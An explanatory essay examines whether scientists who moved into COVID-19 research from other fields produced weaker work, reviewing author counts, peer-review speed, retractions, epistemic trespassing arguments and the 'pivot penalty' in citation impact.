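# The quality of COVID-19 research by scientists from outside the field

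## The rush into COVID-19 research and how its quality can be judged

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that emerged in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. The World Health Organization declared it an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, and by March it was a pandemic. Virologists and epidemiologists (who study how disease spreads through populations) turned to the new coronavirus at once, as did a great many scientists from other fields. By the end of 2020, psychiatrists, cancer researchers and automobile engineers had written papers on COVID-19.

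These outsiders, meaning scientists who published on COVID-19 after building a record in another field, varied widely in how much relevant training they had. A lung physician who began writing about COVID-19 pneumonia already had much of it, while an automobile engineer probably did not. Whether outsiders did worse work than specialists is harder to establish than some confident statements suggest. The question also matters outside medicine because other fields may face a similar influx, including alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

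### Growth and decline of the literature

The fullest count comes from Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*. They searched Scopus, Elsevier's database of scientific publications, for items that mention the virus or the disease in the title, abstract or keywords. By 1 August 2024 they had found 718,660 publications by 1,978,612 authors. COVID-19's share of all new scientific publications peaked at 4.7% in September 2021, stayed between 4.3% and 4.6% for another year, then fell to 1.9% by July 2024.

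An earlier version of the same study, *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (2024), reports that nearly one in ten of all people who published anything in the period published on COVID-19. At the peak, monthly output on the disease exceeded that of whole disciplines such as neuroscience or psychology. Research on Zika, Ebola and H1N1 influenza had also surged and then dropped after those outbreaks, but on a far smaller scale. Recorded COVID-19 deaths fell by more than 95% between their last peak, in February 2022, and the summer of 2023, but the share of papers on the disease had fallen by only about 60% by the summer of 2024.

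The two million authors were not all outsiders. About 1.13 million had published at least five full papers. The remaining 850,000 or so include people at the start of their careers, who had no other field to come from, and some duplicates, because Scopus occasionally splits one person's record in two. Roughly one in eight of the 718,660 items is a letter, a note or an editorial rather than research.

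### How papers came out so fast

COVID-19 research came out quickly partly because researchers posted preprints, which are manuscripts put online before peer review, when other researchers check the work for a journal. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* cites a count by Fraser and colleagues, who found 16,000 COVID-19 publications by the end of April 2020, more than 6,000 of them on preprint servers.

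Journals also sped up review. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* (Helliwell, Bolton and colleagues, 2020) found that journals accepted early COVID-19 articles a median of 5 days after submission, compared with 71.5 days for articles on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease.

Faster review is not necessarily less strict, so it helps to look at what reviewers wrote. *No time for that now!* (Horbach, 2021) did this on a small scale, using review documents published by the *British Medical Journal* and *eLife*. It compared ten COVID-19 papers with ten on other subjects from the same months and ten from a year earlier. The COVID-19 papers took 84 days from submission to publication, against about 200 for each of the other groups, and all of them passed after a single round of review. The reports were almost as long as usual, but reviewers asked less often for new experiments or data, and when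 they did, they tended to add that the work was needed only if it could be done quickly. In some cases editors or reviewers openly admitted to lowering their standards because the subject was urgent. This is direct evidence that review standards were relaxed at these two well-regarded journals, but thirty papers cannot show what happened at weaker ones, and the sample excludes papers that the journals rejected.

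### Covidization and epistemic trespassing

In April 2020, Madhukar Pai, a tuberculosis researcher at McGill University in Montreal, gave the rush its name in a post titled *'Covidisation' of academic research*. He used the word to mean a shift of research effort, money and attention towards the pandemic. Within weeks, he wrote, universities and funders had opened special calls for COVID-19 projects, and some funders had cancelled their regular competitions. The money drew in researchers who had never worked on infectious disease. Pai granted that they were trying to help, but he feared that they would neglect subjects they understood, that many would pursue the same ideas, and that the problem might disappear before they finished their work. He also saw a risk of "getting the research completely wrong, because of lack of training in that area".

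Only that last fear is about the quality of outsiders' work. The others are about waste and what other fields would lose, and they could come true even if every outsider did excellent research. Pai was writing a few weeks into the pandemic, so the post is a warning and does not compare outsiders with anyone else.

Before the pandemic, philosophers already used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement on questions in a field where they lack expertise (Ballantyne, 2018). Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Studies found no such effects.

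Ballantyne holds that expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A person can have one without the other. A statistician, for example, may know how to analyse case counts but not how hospitals decided what to record as a case. Ballantyne argues that people who notice such a gap have reason to become less confident unless they have a defence. The trespasser might have grounds to think that the other field has no relevant evidence, that evidence from their own field settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this last defence to be among the most common but doubts that it often succeeds. He draws on psychological research to argue that people face obstacles in transferring skills between fields, and that those who fail often believe they have succeeded. Even people whose skills do transfer still lack enough of the other field's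 evidence.

Ballantyne objects to researchers holding confident opinions on questions in other fields, not to researchers investigating them. He also recognises that many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from several fields. What killed the dinosaurs, for example, is a question for geologists and climatologists as well as palaeontologists.

Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, defend outsiders who contributed to the debate over COVID-19. They think non-experts should defer on settled matters, such as whether vaccines work. But in their view a scientific consensus deserves trust because people with many kinds of training have tried to disprove it, and in May 2020 nobody had had time to do that for COVID-19. The fatality rate was unknown and epidemiologists' predictions differed enormously. Outsiders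 who tested the emerging view were therefore helping to build a consensus worth deferring to. Much of what governments had to decide also lay outside epidemiology. For instance, the models behind British policy gave every life equal weight, whereas many ethicists would rather count years of life, and epidemiologists have no special authority on which is right.

Levy and Savulescu argue that non-epidemiologists should leave specialist matters alone and are badly placed to referee disputes between epidemiologists. They make a wide exception for mathematical modelling, which they regard as open to many disciplines. A physicist may know the mathematics in an epidemic model very well but be unable to judge its assumptions about infection.

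Both positions welcome outsiders who investigate but distrust those who pronounce on technical matters beyond their training. Levy's later work leans towards the stricter position. Levy (2024) treats the judgements of trespassers as unreliable in *No Trespassing!*, and Levy and Varley hold in *Mind the guardrails* that a trespasser with relevant skills and evidence also needs a good sense of when and to whom to defer. If that is correct, outsiders who took specialists' views seriously should have done better than those who worked alone. Testing this prediction requires a way to measure the quality of their work.

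### Four measures of quality

The easiest measure to obtain is citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given one. Citations measure attention, and COVID-19 papers received an extraordinary amount. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, by April 2020 they were collecting 37% of all citations to work published since the start of that year, and by mid-2024 the figure was 3%. Much of the attention went to items that were hardly research. Among the 300 authors with the greatest citation impact on COVID-19, 41 were journal editors, journalists or columnists, and another 23 owed most of their COVID-19 citations to opinion pieces, letters and short notes. Many of these items came out very early, so the many later papers could cite them. The results also depend on when citations are counted. At the end of 2020, 92 of that year's 100 most-cited papers were about COVID-19, but by August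 2024 the number was 65.

Citations may also be unfair to outsiders in particular. As Levy points out, scientists cite the people whom their community takes seriously. An outsider's paper may be rarely cited because it is weak or because specialists haven't looked at it. The same doubt applies to the pivot penalty, the fall in impact that tends to follow when scientists move away from their earlier work.

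A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper, is a much stronger signal, but it is rare. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found only 40 retracted COVID-19 papers from 2020 to 2022. The rate was lower than for papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza from the same years. Furuse warns that the count is too low, because journals take years to notice and investigate problems and PubMed leaves out some preprints. More fundamentally, journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, so a study with too few patients and no comparison group will usually stay in the record. A low retraction rate is therefore compatible with a great deal of poor research.

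Audits of method come closer to what most people mean by quality. Reviewers grade a sample of papers against a checklist, which may include whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random and whether the authors explained how they chose their patients. The grade is often a judgement of "risk of bias", meaning how likely the design is to have distorted the result. Audits are slow, and the checklists suit clinical studies better than theoretical arguments or mathematical models. They can also miss a study's importance altogether, since a flawless study may answer an unimportant question and a crude early study may turn out to be right.

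Research can also be judged by whether its predictions came true, and Levy and Savulescu list success at prediction among the signs of real expertise. But most papers predict nothing that anyone could check, and many predictions are conditional. For example, a team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill 40 million people worldwide if governments did nothing. Governments intervened heavily, so the actual number of deaths cannot show directly whether the estimate was good. A single correct forecast may also be luck.

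An opinion piece from March 2020 could easily have thousands of citations, no retraction, no method to audit and no forecast to check. The four measures together are of very little help in judging the quality of such a paper.

### Why a poor average does not identify the cause

John Ioannidis, the Stanford physician and epidemiologist who led the Scopus counts, is certain that outsiders did badly. In a presidential address, *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* (2024), he said that most COVID-19 authors "ventured way beyond their expertise" and lacked even basic skills in the areas they entered. He added that too much of the work was hasty and that most of the peer-reviewed literature was of low quality. He was not a neutral observer, since he was the best-known scientific critic of heavy restrictions and appears on his own list of the 40 most influential COVID-19 researchers.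 The larger problem with his argument is that the author counts and quality audits, even taken together, do not show that outsiders wrote the poor papers. They show that many authors came from other fields and that many papers were poor.

An earlier study, *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021), is more careful. It acknowledges possible benefits of the "all hands on deck" response, and lists missing expertise and haste as separate concerns. Their effects are hard to separate. Suppose outsiders and specialists were equally competent, but everyone wrote in a month what would normally take a year, and reviewers accepted most of it. The average paper would be worse than in 2019, and the share of outsiders would have risen at the same time. Those two trends would look the same if outsiders had lowered the average.

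The emergency brought outsiders into COVID-19 research and also relaxed the checks on everyone's COVID-19 papers, a problem statisticians call confounding. Comparing COVID-19 papers with other papers from 2020 does not solve it, because in Horbach's sample the leniency was specific to COVID-19, and papers on other subjects were reviewed much as they had been a year before. The influx may also have caused some of the haste, since every additional manuscript needs an editor and reviewers. Furuse suggests that the flood of submissions may have lowered the quality of papers on other diseases too. If so, even competent outsiders could have done some harm by adding to the number of submissions.

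A fairer test would compare outsiders with specialists who wrote the same kind of COVID-19 paper in the same months, ideally with graders who did not know which papers came from outsiders. This would require knowing what each author had worked on before 2020.

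## Who wrote the COVID-19 papers

Two teams have each traced what hundreds of thousands of COVID-19 authors worked on before the pandemic. One compared the subject of each author's COVID-19 papers with the author's other work, and found that a little over a quarter of established authors had published outside their usual subjects. The other looked for earlier papers on outbreaks and found none for more than nine in ten authors. The teams used somewhat different databases and dates, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from what each counted as relevant experience.

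### Authors by career record

In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis's team analysed the careers of scientists who had published on COVID-19. Scopus listed 720,801 such people by August 2021. The team analysed only the half (360,005) who had written at least five full papers on any subject, which left out most people too junior to have a field. They assigned each author to the subfield in which that person had published most, using a standard scheme that divides science into 174 subfields, such as virology or surgery.

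By the summer of 2021, authors in all 174 subfields had published on COVID-19. The share was highest in emergency and critical care medicine, where 37% of active authors had written about the disease, followed by anaesthesiology (34%), virology (32%), epidemiology (31%) and applied ethics (30%). Physics and astronomy had the lowest share of any broad field, at 1.7%, which was still more than 5,000 people.

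These rates show which fields authors came from, but an anaesthetist who writes about anaesthesia for COVID-19 patients has hardly changed fields. The team therefore also identified the main subfield of each author's COVID-19 work. For 28% of authors, roughly 100,000 people, it was not among the three subfields in which they had published most often. Some came from distant fields, including fisheries, ornithology and architecture, and an expert on solar cells wrote about the epidemiology of COVID-19 among healthcare staff.

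By this rough test, the other 72% stayed within subfields they knew. A scientist's third-ranked subfield might contain only a handful of their papers, and a cardiologist could fail the test because the scheme classifies a paper about heart complications as general medicine.

The share of specialists among the 360,005 established authors depends on how broadly the field is defined. Virologists and epidemiologists together made up about 3%. Adding microbiology, public health and tropical medicine brings the share to about 11%, and counting any background in clinical medicine or public health brings it to 62%.

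Ioannidis's team said that many outsiders were trespassing. They had "anecdotally noted" many papers in which scientists from unrelated fields tackled medical questions about COVID-19, probably without basic knowledge of the subject. They were particularly worried about people who work with some kind of data and assume that they can therefore interpret COVID-19 data. They argued that the resulting errors could survive peer review because the reviewers came from the same pool. But they did not count these papers or assess the quality of the papers in their sample, and they wrote that the extent of the problem was hard to establish because a publication record does not show what other training a person has. The 28% figure therefore does not estimate how many authors were trespassing in Ballantyne's sense.

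The most influential COVID-19 papers were largely the work of scientists with a medical or microbiological background. The team listed the 270 scientists whose COVID-19 papers had the greatest citation impact, excluding journalists and journal editors. Microbiology was one of the two main subfields for 99 of them, general and internal medicine for 60, virology for 56 and immunology for 34 (the same person can be counted under two subfields).

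### Authors by earlier work on outbreaks

Sikdar, Venturini and colleagues (2024), in *What we should learn from pandemic publishing*, used a larger set of 454,242 works from 2020 to 2022, taken from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. They sorted the 1,306,230 authors by what each had published between 2015 and 2019:

- Outbreak scientists had at least one paper on outbreaks or infectious disease epidemiology. There were 100,736 of them, or 7.7% of all authors.
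- Authors from other fields, whom Sikdar and colleagues call "bellwethers", had published something but nothing on those subjects. They numbered 679,424, or 52.0%.
- First-time authors had published nothing in those five years. They numbered 526,070, or 40.3%.

The 7.7% figure understates how much outbreak scientists contributed, because it includes each person once, however much they wrote. Outbreak scientists tended to keep publishing, so they made up a larger share of the people active in any one month. That share was about a quarter in February and March 2020, and still 12% at the end of 2022. At least one outbreak scientist was an author on 38.7% of all works.

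The share of COVID-19 papers with an outbreak scientist among their authors fell as the pandemic went on. It was about half in the first six months and just over a third from January 2021 onward.

The 40.3% is harder to interpret. Sikdar and colleagues describe first-time authors as junior researchers still in training, but they identified them by the absence of recent papers. A doctoral student in a coronavirus laboratory would count, and so would a public health official who had managed outbreaks for twenty years without publishing. New authors also enter science every year, and the article gives no figure from an ordinary year for comparison.

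An earlier presentation by the same team, *The COVID-19 Research Outbreak* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023), offers a partial comparison with other fields. The team defined an expert a little differently, as someone with earlier papers on outbreaks, epidemics, pandemics or infectious diseases, and put experts at about 10% of COVID-19 authors. In deep learning, the branch of AI built on many-layered neural networks, experts were 30–40% of authors in the years before the pandemic. In quantum electrodynamics, an established area of physics, they were more than half. The share of experts in COVID-19 research was clearly unusually small. But if the team applied the same kind of rule to deep learning, most authors there were also new to the subject, so a majority of newcomers may be normal in a fast-growing field.

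### The retractions of 2023

Sikdar and colleagues suggest that the lack of outbreak scientists on so many teams may signal a risk of "misguided scientific practices", and they cite the record number of retractions in 2023. But they did not test whether teams without these scientists had more papers retracted or did worse on any other measure of quality.

The record number of retractions in 2023, more than 10,000, had little to do with COVID-19. *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (*Nature*, 2023) attributes the total to publishers clearing out sham papers and fraudulent peer review. More than 8,000 of the retractions came from one publisher, Hindawi, after paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts) infiltrated its special issues, according to *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (Retraction Watch, 2023).

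Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, keeps a list of retracted or withdrawn COVID-19 papers. Its *Weekend reads* (2023) reported "more than 300" papers on the list in March 2023 and "over 375" by the end of December, an increase of roughly 75 in nine months. Even if journals had retracted every paper on the list in 2023, which they did not, COVID-19 papers would account for less than 4% of that year's retractions. The list may have missed some Hindawi papers that touched on the pandemic, but its count would have to be many times too low for the year's record total to be evidence about COVID-19 research.

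### Where the labels go wrong

The two counts can disagree about the same person. This is how they would probably treat four hypothetical authors:

| Author and COVID-19 paper | Judged by usual subfields | Judged by earlier outbreak papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doctor with no outbreak papers, on ventilating patients | On familiar ground | From another field |
| Surgeon with one outbreak paper from 2016, on a model of national case numbers | Outside usual subfields | Outbreak scientist |
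| Legal scholar with no outbreak papers, on emergency powers | On familiar ground | From another field |
| Solar-cell physicist with no outbreak papers, on infections among hospital staff | Outside usual subfields | From another field |

Sikdar and colleagues' rule matches relevant expertise only in the physicist's case. It puts the intensive-care doctor in the same group as the physicist, although the doctor knows more about ventilating patients than most epidemiologists do. It counts the surgeon as an outbreak scientist because of one paper, which might have described a cluster of infected wounds on a single ward and involved no modelling. Because the rule makes both kinds of mistake, nobody can tell from the published totals whether 7.7% is too low or too high as an estimate of how many authors had the expertise their own papers needed.

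The legal scholar is one of many such authors. The pandemic closed schools, courts and offices, raising questions about teaching, law and work that epidemiologists are not the experts on. Among the authors from other fields in Sikdar and colleagues' count, 12% came from computer science, 8% from psychology and 3.4% from business. Some of the psychologists presumably wrote about loneliness or anxiety during lockdown. Ioannidis's team accept that specialists in almost any field may be fully justified in writing about how COVID-19 affected their own work, giving music and second-language acquisition as examples.

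Even vaccine research included many questions outside virology. In *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development*, Messan, Sulima and colleagues (2023) used software to group 6,946 papers on COVID-19 vaccines by topic. One group of 709 papers covered the psychological and social reasons why people accept or refuse vaccination, and another 474 covered regulation, ethics and logistics. Together these were about one in six of the papers. A virologist writing about vaccine refusal would be working outside their field, but a count that identifies specialists by their earlier papers on outbreaks could well label the virologist a specialist and a psychologist an outsider.

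Very broad categories cause the opposite problem by hiding moves between fields. *Collaboration in the Time of COVID* (Cunningham, Smyth and Greene, 2021) sorted authors into only 19 disciplines to measure how mixed research teams were. Medicine is one of the 19, so a radiologist who starts writing about antiviral drugs would still appear to be working in the same field.

A better label would depend on both the author and the paper. The career comparison comes closer to this because it is based on whether a person's COVID-19 work fell outside their usual subjects. But it can't show whether someone working in a familiar subfield knew enough about the virus, or whether someone in an unfamiliar one had a co-author who did.

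### H1N1, SARS and MERS

Sikdar and colleagues compared papers on COVID-19 with papers on two earlier epidemics, the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–2010 and MERS, which emerged in 2012. Authors from other fields and first-time authors contributed to a "substantially smaller fraction" of the papers on the earlier epidemics. The article gives no percentages.

Ioannidis's team counted 245,222 people with at least five full papers who published on COVID-19 for the first time in 2020. Among the other diseases they examined, HIV/AIDS attracted the most new authors in a single year, with 17,968 in 2016, less than a tenth of the COVID-19 figure. In their busiest years, H1N1 research had 13,983 active authors and Ebola research had 6,855, counting both new and established authors.

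These figures show how large the mobilisation was, but they are little evidence of expertise. COVID-19 was a new disease, so practically everyone who wrote about it in 2020 was doing so for the first time, and the 245,222 would include even a virologist who had worked on coronaviruses for thirty years.

Sikdar and colleagues suggest that, besides the shift in funding Pai described, so many people studied COVID-19 because it disrupted daily life much more than H1N1 or MERS had, many scientists lost access to their laboratories, and journals probably favoured papers on the pandemic. So COVID-19 may have been one of the few subjects some outsiders could still get money for or study from home.

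Ohniwa, Kijima and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer*, traced what they call "converted experts", researchers who moved into coronavirus work after an outbreak. They searched PubMed for people who had published on coronaviruses in the five years before each outbreak, and checked how many of the later papers had one of those people as an author:

| Later papers | Share with an author from the preceding years |
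|---|---|
| Coronaviruses, 2003–2006 (after SARS) | 0.8% |
| Coronaviruses, 2013–2016 (after MERS) | 4.0% |
| Coronaviruses, 2020 (COVID-19) | 0.9% |
| Influenza, 2019 (for comparison) | 24.6% |

The 0.9% figure almost certainly understates by a wide margin how much established coronavirus researchers contributed to the early COVID-19 literature. Ohniwa and colleagues recognised a person only if both name and affiliation matched, so anyone who had changed employer, or whose department was listed under a slightly different name, would be counted as new. PubMed also did not record affiliations for every author before 2014, which makes the SARS figure especially unreliable. For roughly the same months of 2020, Sikdar and colleagues found that about half of all papers had at least one outbreak scientist as an author. Their figure is higher partly because of the difference in matching and partly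 because they accepted a much wider range of earlier work.

Ohniwa and colleagues conclude that newcomers to SARS and MERS research came from related fields, while COVID-19 also drew people from unrelated ones. After SARS, most newcomers had worked on infections in immunology, molecular biology and bioinformatics, and some came from sociology. After MERS, many came from research on influenza and HIV. Some newcomers to COVID-19 research also came from related subjects, such as hepatitis viruses, but a separate group had no background in this type of virus and had previously published on urology, digestive diagnosis, law or public policy.

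This is plausible and agrees with the other counts, but the samples are very unequal. Ohniwa and colleagues inferred the backgrounds of the SARS newcomers from just 70 earlier articles, compared with 681 for MERS and 49,798 for COVID-19. A sample of 70 articles could easily miss a few urologists. Their other conclusion, that most converts stay only briefly, is weaker still, because it relies on coronavirus authors rarely reappearing at the next outbreak, and faulty matching of authors would produce the same pattern.

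### The earlier work of vaccine researchers

The people who contributed most to research on COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, had often moved from another disease but stayed in the same kind of work. Messan and colleagues, who work at the US National Institutes of Health, identified the 141 authors with at least ten papers each on COVID-19 vaccines. These authors wrote or co-wrote 730 of the 6,946 papers. The team collected each author's publications from 2010 to 2019 and checked them by hand against institutional websites and other sources. They counted an author as an expert in a disease if at least five of those papers dealt with it, a much stricter rule than that of Sikdar and colleagues, who required only one paper.

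Influenza, cancer and HIV/AIDS were among the most common areas of expertise, while coronaviruses ranked fifth. Counting only earlier coronavirus work as relevant experience would therefore classify many of the most productive vaccine researchers as outsiders. But eight of the ten most common areas were infectious diseases, and laboratories had spent decades trying to make an HIV vaccine and a universal influenza vaccine. Cancer research also overlaps with this work, since some viruses cause cancer and cancer researchers have long worked on vaccines of their own. Messan and colleagues suggest that coronavirus specialists ranked low because there were few of them before 2020.

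The vaccine papers nevertheless relied heavily on what those few specialists had found. Messan and colleagues found that, among the 68,352 publications the papers cited, coronavirus research received 3.1 times as many citations as any other area. This is close to what researchers should do under Ballantyne's account of expertise. People who had developed vaccines against other viruses had skills that plausibly carried over, and they got the evidence they lacked from the coronavirus literature.

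The citation figures cover all 6,946 papers, so they do not show that the 141 prolific authors were the ones reading the coronavirus literature. Messan and colleagues also did not assess the quality of anyone's work. They included only people with ten or more papers, which left out occasional contributors, who are more likely to have come from distant fields. Still, the study shows that it would be misleading to equate not having worked on coronaviruses with being unqualified.

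### Mixed teams and a proposed expertise statement

An author's background matters less if a colleague has the missing expertise, and many outsiders had such a colleague. In Sikdar and colleagues' count, 90% of works have an author from another field and 38.7% have an outbreak scientist. The two groups must therefore have worked together on at least 130,000 works, or about three-quarters of everything outbreak scientists published on COVID-19. But 61% of works had no outbreak scientist, so people from other fields often worked without one.

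Cunningham and colleagues studied the teams behind 166,356 papers from 2020. They compared each pair of co-authors by how their earlier papers were spread across the 19 disciplines, then averaged the similarity scores for each team. COVID-19 teams were more varied in discipline than 2019 teams of the same size, and smaller than the same researchers' teams on other subjects. More than half of the papers had four or fewer authors. A fifth had more than eight, and these included over 60 of the 100 most-cited papers.

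However, a team that is very mixed by this measure, such as an economist and a computer scientist, may include no one who knows about infectious disease. Sikdar and colleagues believe that including specialists improves research, but the work they cite for this predates the pandemic, and their own count does not test whether mixed teams did better research on COVID-19.

Sikdar and colleagues propose that journals require an "author expertise statement", in which each author would list their expertise relevant to the paper. It could extend the statements many journals already print about who did what. They point out that US federal funders already require research teams to include subject experts. They hope that authors who had to admit a gap in expertise would look for someone to fill it, and they are building a free online platform to help researchers find collaborators in other fields.

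Such a statement would record some of what publication databases miss. The public health official with twenty years of unpublished outbreak work could report that experience, and an intensive-care doctor could claim expertise in ventilation without claiming any in epidemiology. Researchers could also compare papers with and without relevant experts far more accurately than they can now. But authors would be describing their own expertise. If Ballantyne is right that people who fail to carry their skills into a new field often believe they have succeeded, the authors with the most serious gaps may be the least likely to declare them, so an editor would need some way to check the statements.

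## Distance from earlier work and the impact of COVID-19 papers

Scientists who entered COVID-19 research differed in how familiar the work was to them, which counts that sort authors into insiders and outsiders don't capture. A researcher who moves from HIV vaccines to COVID-19 vaccines has less to learn than one who moves from crime statistics to epidemic forecasting. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this distance for tens of millions of papers. They found that the further scientists move from their recent work, the less impact their papers have on average. They call this loss the pivot penalty and also found it in COVID-19 papers.

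Their study comes much closer than the author counts to comparing outsiders with specialists who wrote about the same disease in the same year. But it measures impact mostly by citations and, for COVID-19, by which journals accepted the papers, so its implications for quality depend on whether readers and editors treat outsiders fairly.

### How pivot size works

Hill and colleagues measured pivot size by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new paper with those cited in the scientist's papers from the previous three years. They counted the citations to each journal in the new paper and in the earlier papers. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity of these two lists of counts. The cosine similarity is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared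 counts.

Suppose an author's recent papers cite journal A eight times, journal B twice and journal C never, while the new paper cites them once, twice and seven times. The products add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 12. The lengths of the two citation vectors are √68 (about 8.25) and √54 (about 7.35). Dividing 12 by 8.25 × 7.35 gives a similarity of about 0.20, so the pivot size is about 0.80. If the new paper had cited the journals seven, three and zero times, the pivot size would be only about 0.01.

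Only the proportions matter, so a longer reference list does not by itself make a pivot larger. However, the formula treats any two journals as equally different, so switching from one virology journal to another counts as much as switching from a virology journal to a poetry journal. Hill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 154 research fields in place of about 40,000 journals. Pivots were much smaller, with only 5% of papers scoring above 0.5, but papers with larger pivots still had less impact.

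They illustrate the scale with three real authors of COVID-19 papers:

| Subjects of earlier papers | COVID-19 paper | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|
| Crime statistics, spread on networks | Modelling and forecasting the epidemic | 0.95 |
| Immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines | Whether one vaccine would match all circulating variants | 0.51 |
| MERS in camels, viruses in bats | Isolating the new virus in cell cultures | 0.18 |

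The order is sensible, but the first author was more familiar with epidemics than a pivot size of 0.95 suggests. One earlier paper was about viral processes on networks, and another was about crimes that make further crimes more likely, much as one infection leads to others. Pivot size shows that someone has moved to a different literature, but not whether their skills carried over.

The pivot measure can handle some cases that the simpler labels can't. A legal scholar writing about emergency powers and an intensive-care doctor writing about ventilation would both have small pivots if they cited their usual journals.

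### Impact across science

Hill and colleagues mainly measure impact by the hit rate, the share of papers in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. The average hit rate is 5% by definition. Across 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, the hit rate was 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% for those with the largest.

Average citation rank also fell as pivots grew, from the 58th percentile for the field and year among papers with the smallest pivots to the 36th among those with the largest. Larger pivots went with lower hit rates in 93.5% of the 153 fields that Hill and colleagues could examine. The ten exceptions together contained 0.18% of papers. The three largest were in computing, where the measure may work badly because databases list each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A computer scientist who publishes at the same conference every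 year can therefore appear to be changing subject.

The penalty became steeper over time in 88% of fields. Meanwhile, established scientists have moved somewhat further from their earlier work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that their average pivot size rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025. These values are far below those Hill and colleagues found, so the two studies probably calculate pivots differently.

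Part of the penalty comes from who makes large pivots. If scientists whose papers attract few citations anyway also tend to move around more, distant papers will do badly even if moving costs nothing. Hill and colleagues checked this by comparing papers by the same person. For papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journal, they estimated how much the chance of a hit falls as pivot size goes from 0 to 1:

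| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| All authors' papers | 7.5 percentage points |
| One author's papers | 4.1 percentage points |
| One author's papers in one journal | 3.1 percentage points |

Almost half of the penalty in this sample disappears when papers are compared only with others by the same author. In a different sample, of papers from 2010, about a third disappears. The full penalty, which includes differences between authors, is the right figure for judging how good the average outsider's paper is, and the smaller one is right for estimating what happens when a given scientist changes subject.

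### COVID-19 papers in 2020

Hill and colleagues' data end in December 2020, when papers on COVID-19 had had little time to collect citations, so they estimated each paper's impact from its journal. They calculated what share of the journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 had become hits and used that share as the expected hit rate for every paper it published in 2020. If 12% of a journal's earlier papers were hits, each of its COVID-19 papers scored 12%, regardless of its content or citations.

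The 82,900 COVID-19 papers in the analysis had a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers from 2020. Some of that gap probably arose because the disease was new. Much of the early work appeared in general medical journals and on preprint servers, which even a coronavirus specialist may rarely have cited before.

At a given pivot size, COVID-19 papers appeared in journals with higher hit rates than other papers did. But the expected hit rate was 61% lower for COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots than for those with the smallest, compared with a 59% difference for other 2020 papers. By this measure, outsiders in COVID-19 research fell behind about as much as other scientists who moved that far from their earlier work. The pandemic led to far more papers with large pivots.

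A paper's expected hit rate depends on the journal that published it, so it reflects an editor's decision. The review reports Horbach studied suggest that standards for COVID-19 papers slipped at good journals, and some of the premium may reflect editors' interest in the subject. The measure also can't distinguish a sound paper from a badly flawed one in the same journal. The 61% figure means that authors working far from their earlier research published in less successful journals. This is consistent with weaker work but doesn't show that their papers contained more errors.

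The pattern is also much less consistent across fields than the overall figure suggests. Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots went with lower expected hit rates in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with at least 20 papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers from the same year. If distance made no difference within fields, chance would produce about 50%. Many of these fields are small, so some of the inconsistency is presumably noise. But part of the overall penalty may come from differences between fields. For example, critical-care doctors may have made small pivots and published in journals with high hit rates, while engineers made large pivots and published in journals with lower ones. In that case, the 61% would overstate an author's penalty for moving further than colleagues from the same field.

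The scientists who wrote about COVID-19 do not seem to have been weak. In 83% of fields, they had more impact before the pandemic, on average, than those who did not write about it, and in 82% they had longer careers. But the analysis leaves out some work that may have been worse. It covers only authors with at least five papers, which excludes almost all first-time authors, and only papers with at least five references, which excludes many letters and opinion pieces.

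### The retraction experiment

Comparing papers by the same scientist controls for lasting differences in ability between scientists, but scientists choose when to change subject. Someone might switch because their research is going badly, and their next paper might then have had little impact on any topic. To avoid this problem, Hill and colleagues looked for events outside scientists' control that pushed them away from a line of work.

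Hill and colleagues used retractions, which give researchers who had been building on the retracted paper a reason to move to other topics. They started from 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 scientists who had cited one of them before its retraction. They excluded anyone who had written one of the retracted papers, because their reputations might suffer directly. The comparison group was 162,793 scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate beforehand. Hill and colleagues compared how the two groups changed after the retraction.

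The affected scientists moved slightly further from their earlier work, with pivot size rising by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited a retracted paper more than once, and so probably depended on it more, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. One would expect larger effects in this group if the retractions were responsible.

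It is less certain that the move itself caused the lower hit rate. Hill and colleagues estimate the effect of pivoting by dividing the fall in hit rate by the rise in pivot size. This estimate is valid only if retractions affect a scientist's impact solely by making them move. On that assumption, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 16 to 19 percentage points, roughly three to five times the estimates from comparing papers by the same author. Being forced to move may reduce impact that much more than choosing to. But a retraction can also discredit a whole topic, and then even scientists who stay will attract fewer citations.

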